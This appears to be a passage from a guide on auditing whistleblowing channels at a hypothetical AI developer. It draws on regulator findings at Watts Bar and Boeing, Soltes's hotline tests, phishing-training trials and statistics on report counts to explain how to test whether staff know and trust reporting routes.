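| Has anyone had a negative reaction from a manager after raising a safety issue? | Events that shape what colleagues expect |
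| "How do you feel about using ECP? Are you confident about confidentiality?" | Trust in the Employee Concerns Program, the plant's alternative to going through a manager |
| "Do you feel free to bring concerns to the NRC without fear of retaliation?" | Whether staff think an outside report is more dangerous than an internal one |
| Does the plant have a policy on raising concerns without fear? "What does it say, in general?" | Whether staff know what is in the policy |
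| Do you get feedback after you record a problem? | Whether reporting seems worth the effort |

Employees can easily answer yes to the first question even when the true answer is no. Asking about colleagues often reveals more, because an employee can say that her team is frightened without admitting that she is. In the follow-up procedure, interviewers also ask about pressures that make people reluctant to report, such as long overtime or earlier concerns that nobody dealt with.

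A checker at the invented developer could put her questions in this order:

1. "Tell me about the last time something about a model or a test bothered you. What did you do?"
2. "Suppose that hadn't worked. Where would you have gone next?"
3. "Is there a way to raise it without giving your name?"
4. "Could you show me? Please stop before you send anything."
5. "Has anyone you work with raised a concern in the past two years? What happened afterwards?"
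6. "What would make you hesitate to do the same?"

The first two questions don't mention a policy or a hotline, so they test what the employee remembers without help. The third prompts the employee's memory, and the checker records whether the employee mentioned the anonymous form before or after that question.

The checker can extend the demonstration used in the accessibility review to the safety framework. An engineer who says she knows the framework well can try to find the passage on which tests her team must run. If she can't, the checker asks how she would notice that someone had skipped a required test.

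When an employee has raised a concern before, the checker asks who they told, how soon they got an answer, what changed, and how people treated them afterwards. The checker doesn't need the technical details, which could identify the employee later. The answers can show where concerns stop being passed on. Suppose 9 of 30 randomly chosen employees say they took a safety concern to their manager in the past year. Allowing for sampling error, that suggests at least 330 such employees across the invented developer. If the compliance team's log for the year contains only 12 concerns passed on by managers, nearly all the rest went no further than the manager. Many may have needed only a conversation, but the developer can't know that without looking at how managers decide which concerns to pass on.

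A checker following up a particular complaint has to avoid revealing it through her questions. NRC inspectors ask about similar events in general and also interview a few randomly chosen people from the same work group, which makes it harder to guess who complained.

### What inspectors heard at Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, owns and runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. On 4 January 2016, TVA's inspector general received a hotline complaint about a hostile working environment among the plant's reactor operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was already looking into the same department. *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), a letter the NRC sent that March, concluded that operators did not feel free to raise concerns because they feared retaliation and thought nobody was dealing with the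 concerns. The NRC based this conclusion on interviews, inspections and allegations, and had found no serious safety violations.

TVA had a panel of managers that met regularly to rate the plant's safety culture and could detect problems like this one. In November 2015, while the problem was developing, the panel rated the environment for raising concerns as a strength. It rated the environment acceptable just before the letter and again two months after. According to the NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016), the two acceptable ratings rested partly on short surveys in which high percentages of staff said they were willing to raise concerns. The surveys did not show whether staff expected retaliation or thought anyone would act on their concerns.

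In September 2016, inspectors spoke to 136 people in 17 focus groups and 22 interviews, choosing the focus group members at random from eight departments. Nearly all said they would personally raise a nuclear safety concern, but nearly half thought retaliation was possible. Most did not think that management promptly reviewed concerns or properly resolved them. They were comfortable with their immediate supervisors but hesitant about anyone more senior.

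Inspectors also asked employees what they counted as a nuclear safety concern. Many said they would be unwilling to raise concerns they didn't count as one, such as faulty procedures, work orders closed before the work was finished, and jobs on equipment that was still electrified or under pressure. The inspectors thought these could well affect nuclear safety. An employee could therefore say truthfully that she would report any safety concern, but keep quiet about a dangerous problem because she didn't consider it a safety concern. An engineer at an AI developer who thinks of a skipped test as a "process issue" could do the same.

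The plant's own staff surveys had added to the distrust. Many employees couldn't tell the surveys apart, and because some asked for work unit, length of service, age range and gender, they assumed that none was anonymous. Most could not remember hearing any results. Most had heard of the Employee Concerns Program, but many did not know or did not believe that it was independent of management.

A unanimous answer can prove little. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2017) reports that all 28 people interviewed in a second round that autumn said they were willing to raise nuclear safety concerns and felt free to take them to their direct supervisors. By the calculation above, up to 10 per cent of the workforce might have answered differently, even if the 28 were a random sample and all told the truth. The inspectors still concluded from other things they heard that there were problems across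 the site and that some of the conditions behind the letter extended beyond the operations department.

The inspectors also checked documents. A 2009 order required TVA to review proposed disciplinary actions for signs of retaliation before carrying them out. Inspectors found that for nearly two years Watts Bar had not done some of these reviews, which mattered whether or not any interviewee knew about it. TVA's reply to the March letter had given the regulator inaccurate information on this subject.

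Interviews, records and outside pressure together produced results slowly. TVA and the NRC went to mediation in June 2017, and TVA agreed to a long list of corrective actions, which the NRC made binding in an order. The Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant* reports that TVA officials were still briefing the NRC on their progress in October 2018, more than two and a half years after the letter.

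### Coached answers

Before interviews, a company may tell its staff who the checker is, that the conversation is confidential, and that they are free to speak. It may also remind them where to find the whistleblowing policy, but the results will then reflect what staff know just after a reminder. The company is coaching staff if it tells them what to say or which subjects to avoid.

Coached answers tend to be general and to resemble each other. If seven people say that they "feel empowered to speak up through multiple avenues", the checker can ask each of them to name the avenues and describe the last time they used one. Someone who has memorized the phrase will often have no example, but so may an employee who has never had a concern. An answer without an example is therefore a reason to ask another question, but it doesn't prove coaching.

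The checker should ask the company for every message it sent to staff about the interviews, and ask interviewees what they heard about them in meetings. She can open by asking, "Did anyone talk to you about what we might discuss today?" She can also give short notice, keep the scenarios to herself until the interview, and use a different one each day, because interviewees will talk to each other. If answers are much better on Thursday than on Monday, she shouldn't count the two days as equally good evidence.

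### Turning answers into results

To compare 30 conversations, the checker sorts what people said into categories, which researchers call coding. She writes the categories before the interviews and keeps knowledge apart from willingness. It also helps to record what an answer is based on. Here is how she might code four answers at the invented developer to a scenario about a skipped test:

| Answer | Knows the anonymous form? | Would report? | Based on |
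|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd use the web form. I did last spring, and they wrote back within a week" | Yes, without a prompt | Yes | Own experience |
| "There's a form, but I wouldn't touch it. Someone on my old team complained and got moved" | Yes, without a prompt | No | A colleague's experience |
| "Is that the form in the January email? I suppose I'd try it" | Only after a prompt | Probably | No experience |
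| "We're all free to raise concerns here" | Not shown | Not shown | No example |

The fourth answer is the most favourable to the company and contains the least information. If the checker coded it as "willing", a coached workforce would get an excellent result.

Two people should code the notes separately and then discuss their disagreements, as with the free-text answers in the knowledge test. They should finish coding before they look at the survey results, which could bias how they interpret ambiguous remarks. They shouldn't count comments from a focus group as independent answers, since the members influence each other.

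If five interviewees describe the same engineer losing her project after a complaint, the checker should record one possible case of retaliation to investigate and five people who may be less willing to raise concerns because of it. Even if the company later shows that it moved the engineer for another reason, the five may still keep quiet until they hear a convincing explanation.

NRC inspectors can record an adverse observation when more than one person in a work group is hesitant or unwilling to raise concerns, even if only with certain managers. This low threshold suits a small sample, in which two such people may be the only sign of a problem that affects the whole team.

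### Keeping interviewees out of the report

A report can expose an interviewee without naming her. Suppose she says, "When I told my lead the biology tests weren't finished, he took me off the launch." The checker might rewrite this as "One employee said that a manager had removed her from a project after she questioned whether tests were complete." Most readers couldn't identify the employee, but the manager, the person she has most reason to fear, would recognise her immediately.

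If several people in different teams have described similar treatment, the report can say that some managers take work away from staff who question unfinished tests. If there is only one case, the checker should leave it out unless the employee agrees to include it. The checker can ask the employee privately whether she wants to make a formal report, and explain what protection she would have. Direct quotations need the same caution, because colleagues can recognise a favourite expression. A minimum group size protects interview results as it does survey results.

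The checker should also write the summary, since it may be the only part that directors read. *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the nuclear industry's safety record, quotes a finding that the plant's Employee Concerns Program, not the independent investigators, had written the executive summary of one report. Consultants hired by TVA's inspector general found that management had inappropriately influenced the outcome of supposedly independent investigations into the plant's safety culture, according to the TVA OIG's *NTD Consulting Group, LLS's Assessment of TVA's Evaluation*. Managers at the invented developer can correct factual errors in a draft and publish their own response, but they shouldn't see the interview notes or edit the conclusions.

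### The Boeing panel

Interviews can also show that a company's documents describe a system its staff don't recognise. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety processes. The panel started work in 2023, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, published its report in February 2024. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, ran seven surveys, held more than 250 interviews and met employees at six company sites.

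The panel found that the written procedures for Boeing's safety management system, the company-wide method for finding and controlling risks, reflected international and FAA frameworks. But the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, and employees were confused about their own part in the system. Staff also did not understand which of Boeing's several channels for reporting safety concerns to use, or when. A reviewer who read only the documents would have counted each additional channel as a strength.

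The panel also described a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else over safety culture. Interviewees doubted that the reporting systems would keep communication open and protect people from retaliation. Some interviewees were engineers who check the safety of aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing had reorganised their management to make interference harder. The panel considered this an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough first.

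The report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. A panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, and the FAA was already auditing Boeing's production lines when the report was published. Two days after publication, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to address the results of both the audit and the expert review. Boeing delivered the plan at the end of May, which included improvements to its employee reporting system. Because the accident and the audit came at the same time, it is hard to say how much of this was due to the interviews alone.

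## Sending test reports through the reporting channel

An interview can show that an engineer knows about the anonymous form and would use it, but if the form sends her report to the inbox of someone who left the company last year, she has warned nobody. This can be worse than having no form, because she thinks she has reported the danger and has little reason to try another route. The accessibility review won't catch this fault because its participants stop before submitting a report.

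Many organisations never look for such faults. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and the Institute of Internal Auditors surveyed their members in the winter of 2022–23 for *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*. Three-quarters of the 1,600 respondents said their organisation had a hotline programme, but only 39 per cent of those programmes underwent formal audits. Two-thirds of organisations assessed their programme partly by counting complaints, although a low count can result from either a broken form or a company without problems.

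American prisons have stricter rules. The PREA Resource Center's *PREA Audit Site Review Instructions* (2022), which implement standards under the Prison Rape Elimination Act, require auditors to test on site the internal and external methods that prisoners, staff and third parties can use to report sexual abuse.

### Soltes's test of corporate hotlines

In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested hotlines at large American companies by sending them questions about possible misconduct. An earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), gives the method and figures in detail.

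Eugene Soltes, of Harvard Business School, began with 3,643 listed American companies. He kept the 685 that belonged to the S&P 500 or the S&P 400 midcap index, because smaller companies might find several reports in two months suspicious and often had no online form. He then drew 250 of these at random. Larger companies are more likely to have a compliance department, so he expected his sample to make hotlines look better than they are.

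He then tried the phone lines and websites. He rang each hotline, said he wanted to make an anonymous report, and ended the call once someone confirmed that he could. He couldn't test anything at 19 companies, because some companies put the contact details behind a staff login. Of the other 231 companies, 49 (about one in five) had at least one obstacle to reporting.

Soltes counted 53 obstacles of twelve kinds, 43 of them on websites, five on phone lines and five in email. The most common, with 20 cases, was a link to the hotline vendor's general home page, where an employee could not find her own company's form. Another 13 web forms had required fields, such as location, that did not list the right answer for the company. Emails to four addresses bounced, and a fifth address, meant for anonymous reports, accepted messages only from company accounts. At one company, the employee who answered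 the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number. She later used caller ID to call him back, explained that he had reached the hotline after all, and offered to take an anonymous report, even though she had his phone number.

A company's characteristics explained little about whether its hotline worked. Companies with a lower predicted risk of weak financial controls were more likely to have obstacles. A developer's general reputation for good management is therefore no substitute for trying the form. Soltes suspects that many channels work at first and then deteriorate as addresses and vendors change, though he did not follow them over time.

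To see whether anyone answered, he wrote four anonymous questions:

- May the company lend its car park to a school event at the request of a city councillor who votes on zoning?
- Should an employee follow a supervisor's instruction to delay paying invoices?
- Does a colleague's attendance at a neo-Nazi rally violate company policy?
- What should an employee do if his religion forbids alcohol and his manager gives clients to the people who drink with them?

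Soltes submitted the questions in random order over two months in 2017, by web form where he could and otherwise by email. He gave up on phone reports because what the company received depended too much on the person taking notes. Four questions for each company would have made 1,000, but his results cover 638, probably because some companies had no online channel he could use.

About two weeks after each submission he looked for a reply. Companies had failed to answer 64 of the 638 questions (10 per cent), either closing them without an answer or letting 14 days pass. The first reply that wasn't automatic took 4.7 days on average. These results are much better than cynics about hotlines would predict, but the prompt answers weren't always good. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more facts, about half approved the loan and half refused it.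 Two companies referred the question about invoices to human resources.

Soltes could not see what happened inside the companies. He didn't answer their follow-up questions, so he never learned how most of them would have resolved the matter. A company that closed a question without replying might have investigated it first. He also counted replies that came after his deadline as failures. One company answered after three weeks and apologised that "something happened with the mailbox".

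### Running a test report

A developer that tests its own channel can see both sides of the exchange. At the invented developer, the chair of the board's audit committee authorises the test in writing, because the compliance team shouldn't decide when to test itself. A coordinator in internal audit knows the dates, the wording and the case numbers, and can stop the test at any time. Everyone who handles reports knows that a few test reports arrive each year, but not when.

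Some testers warn recipients about each test. In Know Your Threat's *Hotline Accessibility Testing* (2018), a practitioner describes emailing recipients the fictitious name used in each test call so that they could ignore the report. Such tests can still find faults at the vendor. The practitioner's first call went to a different organisation because the vendor's list of locations was outdated and both organisations had a site on a street with the same name. But these tests can't show how quickly recipients respond, because the recipients are expecting them.

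The checker's report might read:

> I'm not sure if this is the right place. Suppose a team wants to publish its safety summary next month but one of the tests in the framework won't be finished. Is it OK if they just write "in progress"? Nothing's gone out yet. I'd rather not say which team I'm in.

Soltes made the wording untidy on purpose, because compliance officers told him that his first drafts were too precise and well formatted to pass for real reports. He also asked about conduct that hadn't happened yet, which gave companies less to investigate. As a result, such a report tests how a company answers a question, and shows less about how it would handle an accusation.

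A test report must not point to a real person, even by accident. If it mentions a summary due to be published next month and only one team plans to publish one, that team's members will come under suspicion, so the coordinator checks the scenario against the company's actual plans. The scenario also shouldn't describe an immediate danger, because the incident team might shut down a training run in response.

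It is harder to test whether a complaint about the head of compliance bypasses that person. Radical Compliance's *Ways to Test Your External Hotline* suggests naming the usual recipient as the suspect. That puts a false accusation against a real person into a case system, where someone may find it years later. The developer can instead create a fictitious manager in the system, with a temporary email address, and make her the usual recipient for one type of complaint. The checker then files a complaint of that type against her and sees who receives it.

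The checker sends the report from her own phone or home computer, as a careful whistleblower would, and notes whether the form requires a login or a work email address. If she receives a case number and a password, she logs back in, answers the investigator's questions and asks one of her own. But four of the 214 phone hotlines that Soltes examined used answering machines or message services, so the company couldn't ask anonymous callers questions.

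The tester records when she sent the report, when an automatic receipt arrived, when a person first replied, when she received an update and when the company closed the case. The automatic receipt needs a separate entry because it shows only that the software works. Afterwards, the coordinator adds times recorded inside the company, such as when somebody first opened the report.

The checker also compares what she sent with what the investigator received. Radical Compliance describes a British compliance officer who arranged seven test calls, all of which should have reached him. Only two arrived with all the information the callers had given, and the call he made himself, in broken French, was among the other five.

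The coordinator reveals the test when the update arrives or its deadline passes. She reveals it sooner if an investigator is about to interview someone, search an employee's messages or hire outside help. Before taking any of these steps on an anonymous report, investigators give her the case number and ask whether the report is a test, so she doesn't need to see the real reports. If a test report seems to be lost, she starts looking for it immediately, because real reports may be getting lost in the same way.

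Internal audit keeps each test's authorisation, text, replies and times separate from real case files. Radical Compliance mentions deleting test records from the hotline system so that they don't distort the statistics. It would be safer to label them as tests and exclude them from the counts, since staff who routinely delete test cases could delete a real one by mistake.

### What four test reports can establish

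The invented developer promises to acknowledge every report within two business days and to provide an update within 30 days. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes similar times in OpenAI's policy. The checker sends four test reports over a year, with these results:

| Test report | Acknowledged on time? | Updated on time? |
|---|---|---|
| Web form, from a home computer on a Monday | Yes | Yes, on day 19 |
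| Phone hotline, on a Wednesday evening | Yes | Yes, on day 28 |
| Web form, from a private phone on a Friday night | Yes, on Tuesday | No |
| Web form, from a contractor's account | No | No |

The developer promised to acknowledge every report, so a single unacknowledged report shows that it isn't keeping that promise. When the contractor's report goes unacknowledged, the coordinator traces it and finds that the form's required list of departments has no entry for contractors. The sender chose "other", which the system forwards to a mailbox that nobody reads. The developer should check that mailbox the same day, since it may contain real warnings.

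The four reports are much weaker evidence of how often the channel fails. Three of the four were acknowledged, which is 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 30 to 95 per cent. Two of the four received updates on time, and the interval for that rate runs from about 15 to 85 per cent. Both intervals are calculated as if the four were a random sample of reports, but the checker chose the routes to look for weak points.

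Bad luck could explain the missing acknowledgment. If the channel acknowledged 95 per cent of reports on time, at least one of four tests would still fail about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for the late updates, because at the same rate two or more of the four would miss the deadline only about 1.4 per cent of the time. But the team that writes the updates never received the contractor's report, so it failed only once, on the Friday report.

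Four successes would have been weak evidence that the channel works, because a channel that fails half the time would pass all four tests once in every sixteen attempts. As with the interviews, it would take 29 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one report in ten fails. Soltes cites figures from the hotline vendor NAVEX showing that the median company received 1.4 reports per 100 employees in 2016. That would be about 28 a year at a company with 2,000 employees, so running 29 tests in a year would roughly double the investigators' caseload. A few tests a year are useful for finding faults, but the records of real cases are a better source for estimating how often the channel fails.

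### Tracing a closed case

Records also show what the company did about a report, which a test that ends after 30 days can't show. *Is Your Ethics Program Working?* (Fratto, 2026), a handout from the vendor Ethics Suite, recommends tracking reports from submission through investigation to corrective action, the kind of tracking the US Justice Department asks about.

The checker picks closed cases at random from the log, including some that the company closed within a day. For each, she reads the original report and finds out who investigated it, whether that person was independent of the people accused, what evidence they looked at and what the company told the reporter. She then checks whether the company carried out the remedy it promised. Suppose the invented developer closed a report about a skipped safety test with the note "team reminded of the framework". The checker asks for the test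 results and learns that the team never ran the test, which no test report would have uncovered.

A hotline does little good if nobody properly investigates the reports it receives. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, the company did not adequately investigate the allegations it could have acted on. A later investigation found more than seven calls over two years that could have exposed a single theft scheme early. The scheme cost the company more than $100,000, and the manager thought that a proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

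Tracing misses any report that never became a case, such as the contractor's. To find these, the checker can compare the vendor's list of reports with the company's own log. If the vendor passed on 31 reports and the log contains 28, three need explaining. She can also check the log for concerns that employees described in interviews.

Juliette Gust of Ethics Suite warns in JD Supra's *Auditing Your Hotline and Case Management System* that an audit of this kind needs enough cases. If a young AI developer has closed only five or six, the checker should read them all. Someone on the compliance team should first remove names and project details that could identify the reporters, and the checker should contact anonymous reporters only through their case numbers.

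### Is the deception justified?

An unannounced test report misleads the people who read it. Soltes's university decided that his study was not research on human subjects because he was writing to firms rather than people. This is not very convincing, since people read the questions and tried to help. The university's lawyers worried instead that a company might act on a false statement and lose money. So, besides asking about future conduct, Soltes added words such as "suppose", sent nothing after the first message and agreed not to name the companies.

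Some companies did real work anyway. In reply to the question about invoices, one said it had consulted its chief financial officer, and another said it had engaged an outside forensics expert. Soltes cites these replies as evidence that companies took the question seriously, but they also show that a test can take up staff time and money. A developer testing its own channel can limit this burden in ways that he couldn't. It can tell investigators in advance that tests occur, stop a test before anyone hires an expert, and explain the test afterwards to everyone who worked on it.

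Test reports also take investigators' time away from real ones. At a company that receives 28 real reports a year, four tests would make up one in eight reports. The coordinator should postpone a test while the team is handling an urgent case, and choose scenarios that an investigator can deal with in an hour or two.

The risk to trust is harder to estimate. ACFE and The IIA concluded that trust is the foundation of an effective hotline, and employees who hear about test reports may fear that an investigator will dismiss their own report as a test. The developer needs to require investigators to treat every report as real until the coordinator tells them otherwise. It should also tell staff how many tests it sent, what went wrong and what it fixed, and promise never to use a test to identify employees who complain. Neither Soltes nor the survey measured how employees react to test reports,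 so the developer should ask about this in its own interviews.

None of this would justify sending an invented report to the California Attorney General or any other authority. Public investigators haven't agreed to the test, and a false report could be an offence. The checker can just confirm that the phone number and web address in the policy are correct.

A company can find most broken channels without deceiving anyone. Of the 53 obstacles in Soltes's study, 48 were on websites and phone lines, which he checked without submitting a report. The invented developer could openly run the same checks every month and use unannounced reports only to learn whether anyone replies when they aren't expecting a test. A few unannounced reports each year seem justified, because otherwise a contractor with a real warning may be the first to discover the unread mailbox.

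## Judging the results and acting on them

The checker at the invented developer now has six results about the anonymous channel:

- 98 per cent of employees signed the annual notice.
- 9 of 15 employees found the channel within three minutes.
- 75 per cent of survey respondents picked it from a list.
- All 30 interviewees knew it.
- 11 of those 30 said they would not use it against a senior executive.
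- The company acknowledged three of four test reports on time.

The six average about 79 per cent, counting the 19 interviewees who would use the channel. That figure is meaningless, because a high signature rate can't make up for a broken form.

### Reconciling results that disagree

Most of these results are compatible. Finding a page is harder than picking its name from a list. Even if 75 per cent of employees could find it, about 15 per cent of random groups of 15 would include nine or fewer who could. The acknowledgment was missed because the form has no entry for contractors, and the developer has to fix the form whatever the survey found.

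The survey and the interviews conflict. If 75 per cent of employees knew the channel, the chance that 30 randomly chosen interviewees would all know it is 0.75³⁰, or about 2 in 10,000. At 81 per cent, the top of the survey's margin of error, the chance is still only about 2 in 1,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the conflict, and the checker should look for other causes.

The company may have reminded staff about the policy just before the interviews. To test whether a reminder affected the results, the checker can ask the survey question to 50 randomly chosen employees who have not yet been surveyed. If nearly all of them now answer correctly, the reminder has probably worked on everyone, and surveying another 50 employees three months later will show how much of the effect lasts. If about three-quarters answer correctly, a company-wide reminder does not explain the interview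 results.

Managers may also have influenced who was interviewed, so the checker compares the people she met with her original random list. Suppose managers had replaced 10 of the 30. The other 20 all knew the channel too. If only 75 per cent of employees knew it, that would happen about three times in a thousand, so the replacements can't be the whole explanation. She should still interview the 10 people she missed.

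Some interviewees may have looked up the answer. If the checker's notes show that 8 of the 30 opened the intranet before naming the channel, only 22 (73 per cent) knew it unaided. That figure no longer conflicts with the survey result, provided the survey told people not to look anything up. The checker may also have marked the interviews too generously. "There's a form on the intranet" could also mean the human resources complaints form, so she should re-mark the interview answers using the survey's rules.

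Knowledge may really have improved, for example if the company posted a prominent link to the channel after the survey but before the interviews. If the checker can't establish the cause, she should report both results but rely on the survey to estimate how many employees know the channel, because it had more respondents and included wrong options that helped identify people who had confused two forms. She should look just as hard for an explanation when a surprising result is bad for the company.

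The 11 refusals are more believable than the 30 correct answers. Coached or hand-picked interviewees would probably hide their distrust, so the true share may be higher than 11 in 30. Even without that bias, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is about 22 to 54 per cent, or roughly 440 to 1,090 of the developer's 2,000 employees. The checker could tell the board that perhaps two-thirds to three-quarters of employees know the channel, that many would not use it against an executive, and that nobody was reading some contractors' reports.

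### Whether people who know the channel use it

Teaching every employee about the channel may not produce more reports. Researchers have struggled to test this because real whistleblowers are hard to find, so many studies ask people what they would do in a hypothetical case.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. A factor that looks important in a survey may therefore matter less when an employee decides whether to report real wrongdoing. But the combined studies had different designs, and data on several factors covered only intention or only actual reporting.

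*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) compared real and imagined decisions in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Oelrich asked people who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company whether they had reported it, and asked everyone else whether they would. On a scale from 1 (no, or very unlikely) to 5 (yes, or very likely), the imagined decisions averaged 3.35 and the 233 real ones averaged 2.70. The real answers could only be 1 or 5, so about 42 per cent of those people had reported.

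Fear also mattered more in real cases than in imagined ones. Each point on a five-point scale of fear was associated with a drop of 0.32 points in reporting among people who had faced a real case, but only 0.08 among those who imagined one. One version of the analysis found no significant difference between the groups, but the others suggest that people underestimate how much fear will affect them. The survey also missed anyone who had lost their job after reporting, because it asked only about respondents' current employers.

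Oelrich found some evidence that knowledge helps. Employees who knew of more compliance measures at their company, such as a code of conduct, training or a compliance officer, were more likely to have reported. But reporting could also increase knowledge, since someone who reports a fraud may learn by doing so that the company has a compliance officer. The same measures had no significant link with fear of retaliation. So at the invented developer, probably fewer than the 19 interviewees who said they would report an executive would actually do it, and more training may do little to persuade the other 11.

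### A trial of phishing training

A company may see too few whistleblowing reports to test whether training leads to more of them. But it can send staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to trick people into clicking harmful links, and count how many people click.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. In the fifth, anyone who clicked saw an error message.

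The trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email made far more difference, with about 2 per cent of recipients clicking on a message about resetting a password and 31 per cent on one about holiday policy. All staff also had to take an annual security course, but those who had taken it recently were not significantly less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. This comparison is weaker evidence because it had no untrained group.

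Staff ended more than half of the training sessions within 10 seconds and completed only 24 per cent. People who finished an interactive session were about 19 per cent less likely to click a phishing link later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though people who choose to finish may already be more careful.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility to phishing fell by 52 per cent within six to eight months of training. Researchers need an untrained comparison group to attribute a fall like this to training, because switching from tempting emails to dull ones could by itself reduce clicks by more than half.

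The content of the training may matter too. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues studied 17 phishing campaigns among 19,341 university staff. About 20 per cent of people who clicked on one email also clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who had not. They attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people, but estimate that a click, together with the training page that followed, raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged staff to report suspicious emails, or used emotional framing, largely removed this effect. The study was not a randomised trial, but it suggests that whistleblowing training should tell staff what to do next as well as what the rules are.

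The phishing results apply only partly to whistleblowing. Someone who clicks on a phishing email usually acts in seconds, while busy with something else. An engineer who discovers that a safety test was skipped has days to think and can read the policy, so knowing where to find it may help her more than phishing training helped hospital staff. But if she stays silent because she fears her manager, a course may help her less. Ho and colleagues counted clicks at a single organisation and did not study whether training made staff report suspicious emails faster, which would have been a closer parallel to whistleblowing.

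The invented developer could use the same method by giving a new whistleblowing course to 1,000 employees chosen at random and to the other 1,000 three months later. Just before the second group starts, the checker would test a random sample from each group. With 160 answers per group, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference of about 10 points. The comparison would show whether the course improved knowledge, but not whether anyone would report a real danger.

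### What the number of reports means

Boards often see a count of whistleblowing reports long before they see results from a knowledge test, and they can easily mistake a low count for good news. Twelve safety reports in a year could mean that staff noticed 15 problems and reported 80 per cent of them, or that they noticed 120 and reported 10 per cent.

Staff may report little because there is little to report, because they don't recognise a problem or know the channel, or because they are afraid. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* adds that they may think reporting is futile. The checker's other evidence can help her tell these explanations apart. Low scores on the knowledge test suggest that staff don't recognise problems or don't know the channel. If staff know the channel but say in interviews that they wouldn't use it, they are more likely to be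 afraid or to think reporting is futile, and she can ask which.

To test whether problems are rare, she needs a source other than reports. Suppose internal audit finds ten skipped safety tests at the invented developer, and staff had reported only two. Most of the skipped tests that audit could find would then have gone unreported, so the low number of reports wouldn't show that problems are rare. Ten cases are too few to estimate the reporting rate precisely, and audit probably misses skipped tests that a team deliberately hid.

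Some executives want few reports. The hotline vendor NAVEX Global (2018) described leadership teams whose stated goal was zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff about the channel or by making them uncomfortable using it. According to *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020), managers who dislike reports have changed the hotline's phone number, ignored reports or retaliated against the people who made them.

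The best large-scale evidence suggests that a higher number of internal reports is often a good sign. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier draft, reports that when a company's use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies), it had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. The draft also found no evidence that active use of internal channels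 was associated with more reports to regulators.

Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. If serious misconduct were the main cause of both, those companies should have had more lawsuits. The result fits the idea that reports let managers deal with problems early, but the study doesn't show that raising the number of reports would prevent lawsuits. The companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less. A well-run company might encourage reports and, for other reasons, face fewer lawsuits.

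The result is also hard to apply to AI safety. In *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, Fox notes that the largest category of reports concerned human resources, and a dangerous model may break no law and lead to no lawsuit. The invented developer should therefore count safety reports separately. It might receive only three in a typical year, which is too few to read much into a change. Even if the average stayed at three, chance would produce six or more in about one year in twelve.

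### Setting pass marks in advance

The developer should decide what counts as a good result before it sees any. Otherwise a board that hoped for 90 per cent and got 75 may persuade itself that 75 was always respectable. These marks might suit the invented developer:

| Who or what the checker tests | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | Pick the anonymous channel from a list | 80 per cent |
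| Covered employees | Contact the incident team the same day | 95 per cent of the whole group |
| Managers | Recognise a possible protected disclosure | 90 per cent |
| People who approve releases or handle incidents | Tell a 24-hour case from a 15-day case | Everyone |
| Contractors' accounts | Open the reporting form | Every account tested |
| The reporting channel | Acknowledge a report within two business days | Every test report |

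These numbers are judgements, and the developer should base them on what would happen if someone didn't know the answer. If four engineers watch a training run together and each has an 80 per cent chance of knowing whom to call, the chance that none of them knows is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. An engineer who watches alone has a one in five chance of not knowing. People who work alone at night therefore need a higher mark than people who can ask a colleague. The calculation for four engineers assumes that their knowledge is independent, but teammates who learned from the same manager may all have learned the same mistake.

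The developer must also decide how to treat missing answers and unclear results. Suppose 190 of the 200 covered employees take the test and 184 pass. That is 97 per cent of those who answered but only 92 per cent of the whole group, so the group fails under the rule in the table. The survey's 75 per cent is below the 80 per cent mark for all employees, but given the margin of error, the true rate could still reach 80. Adding a new link or sending a short reminder takes little effort, so the developer can reasonably treat an unclear result as a failure.

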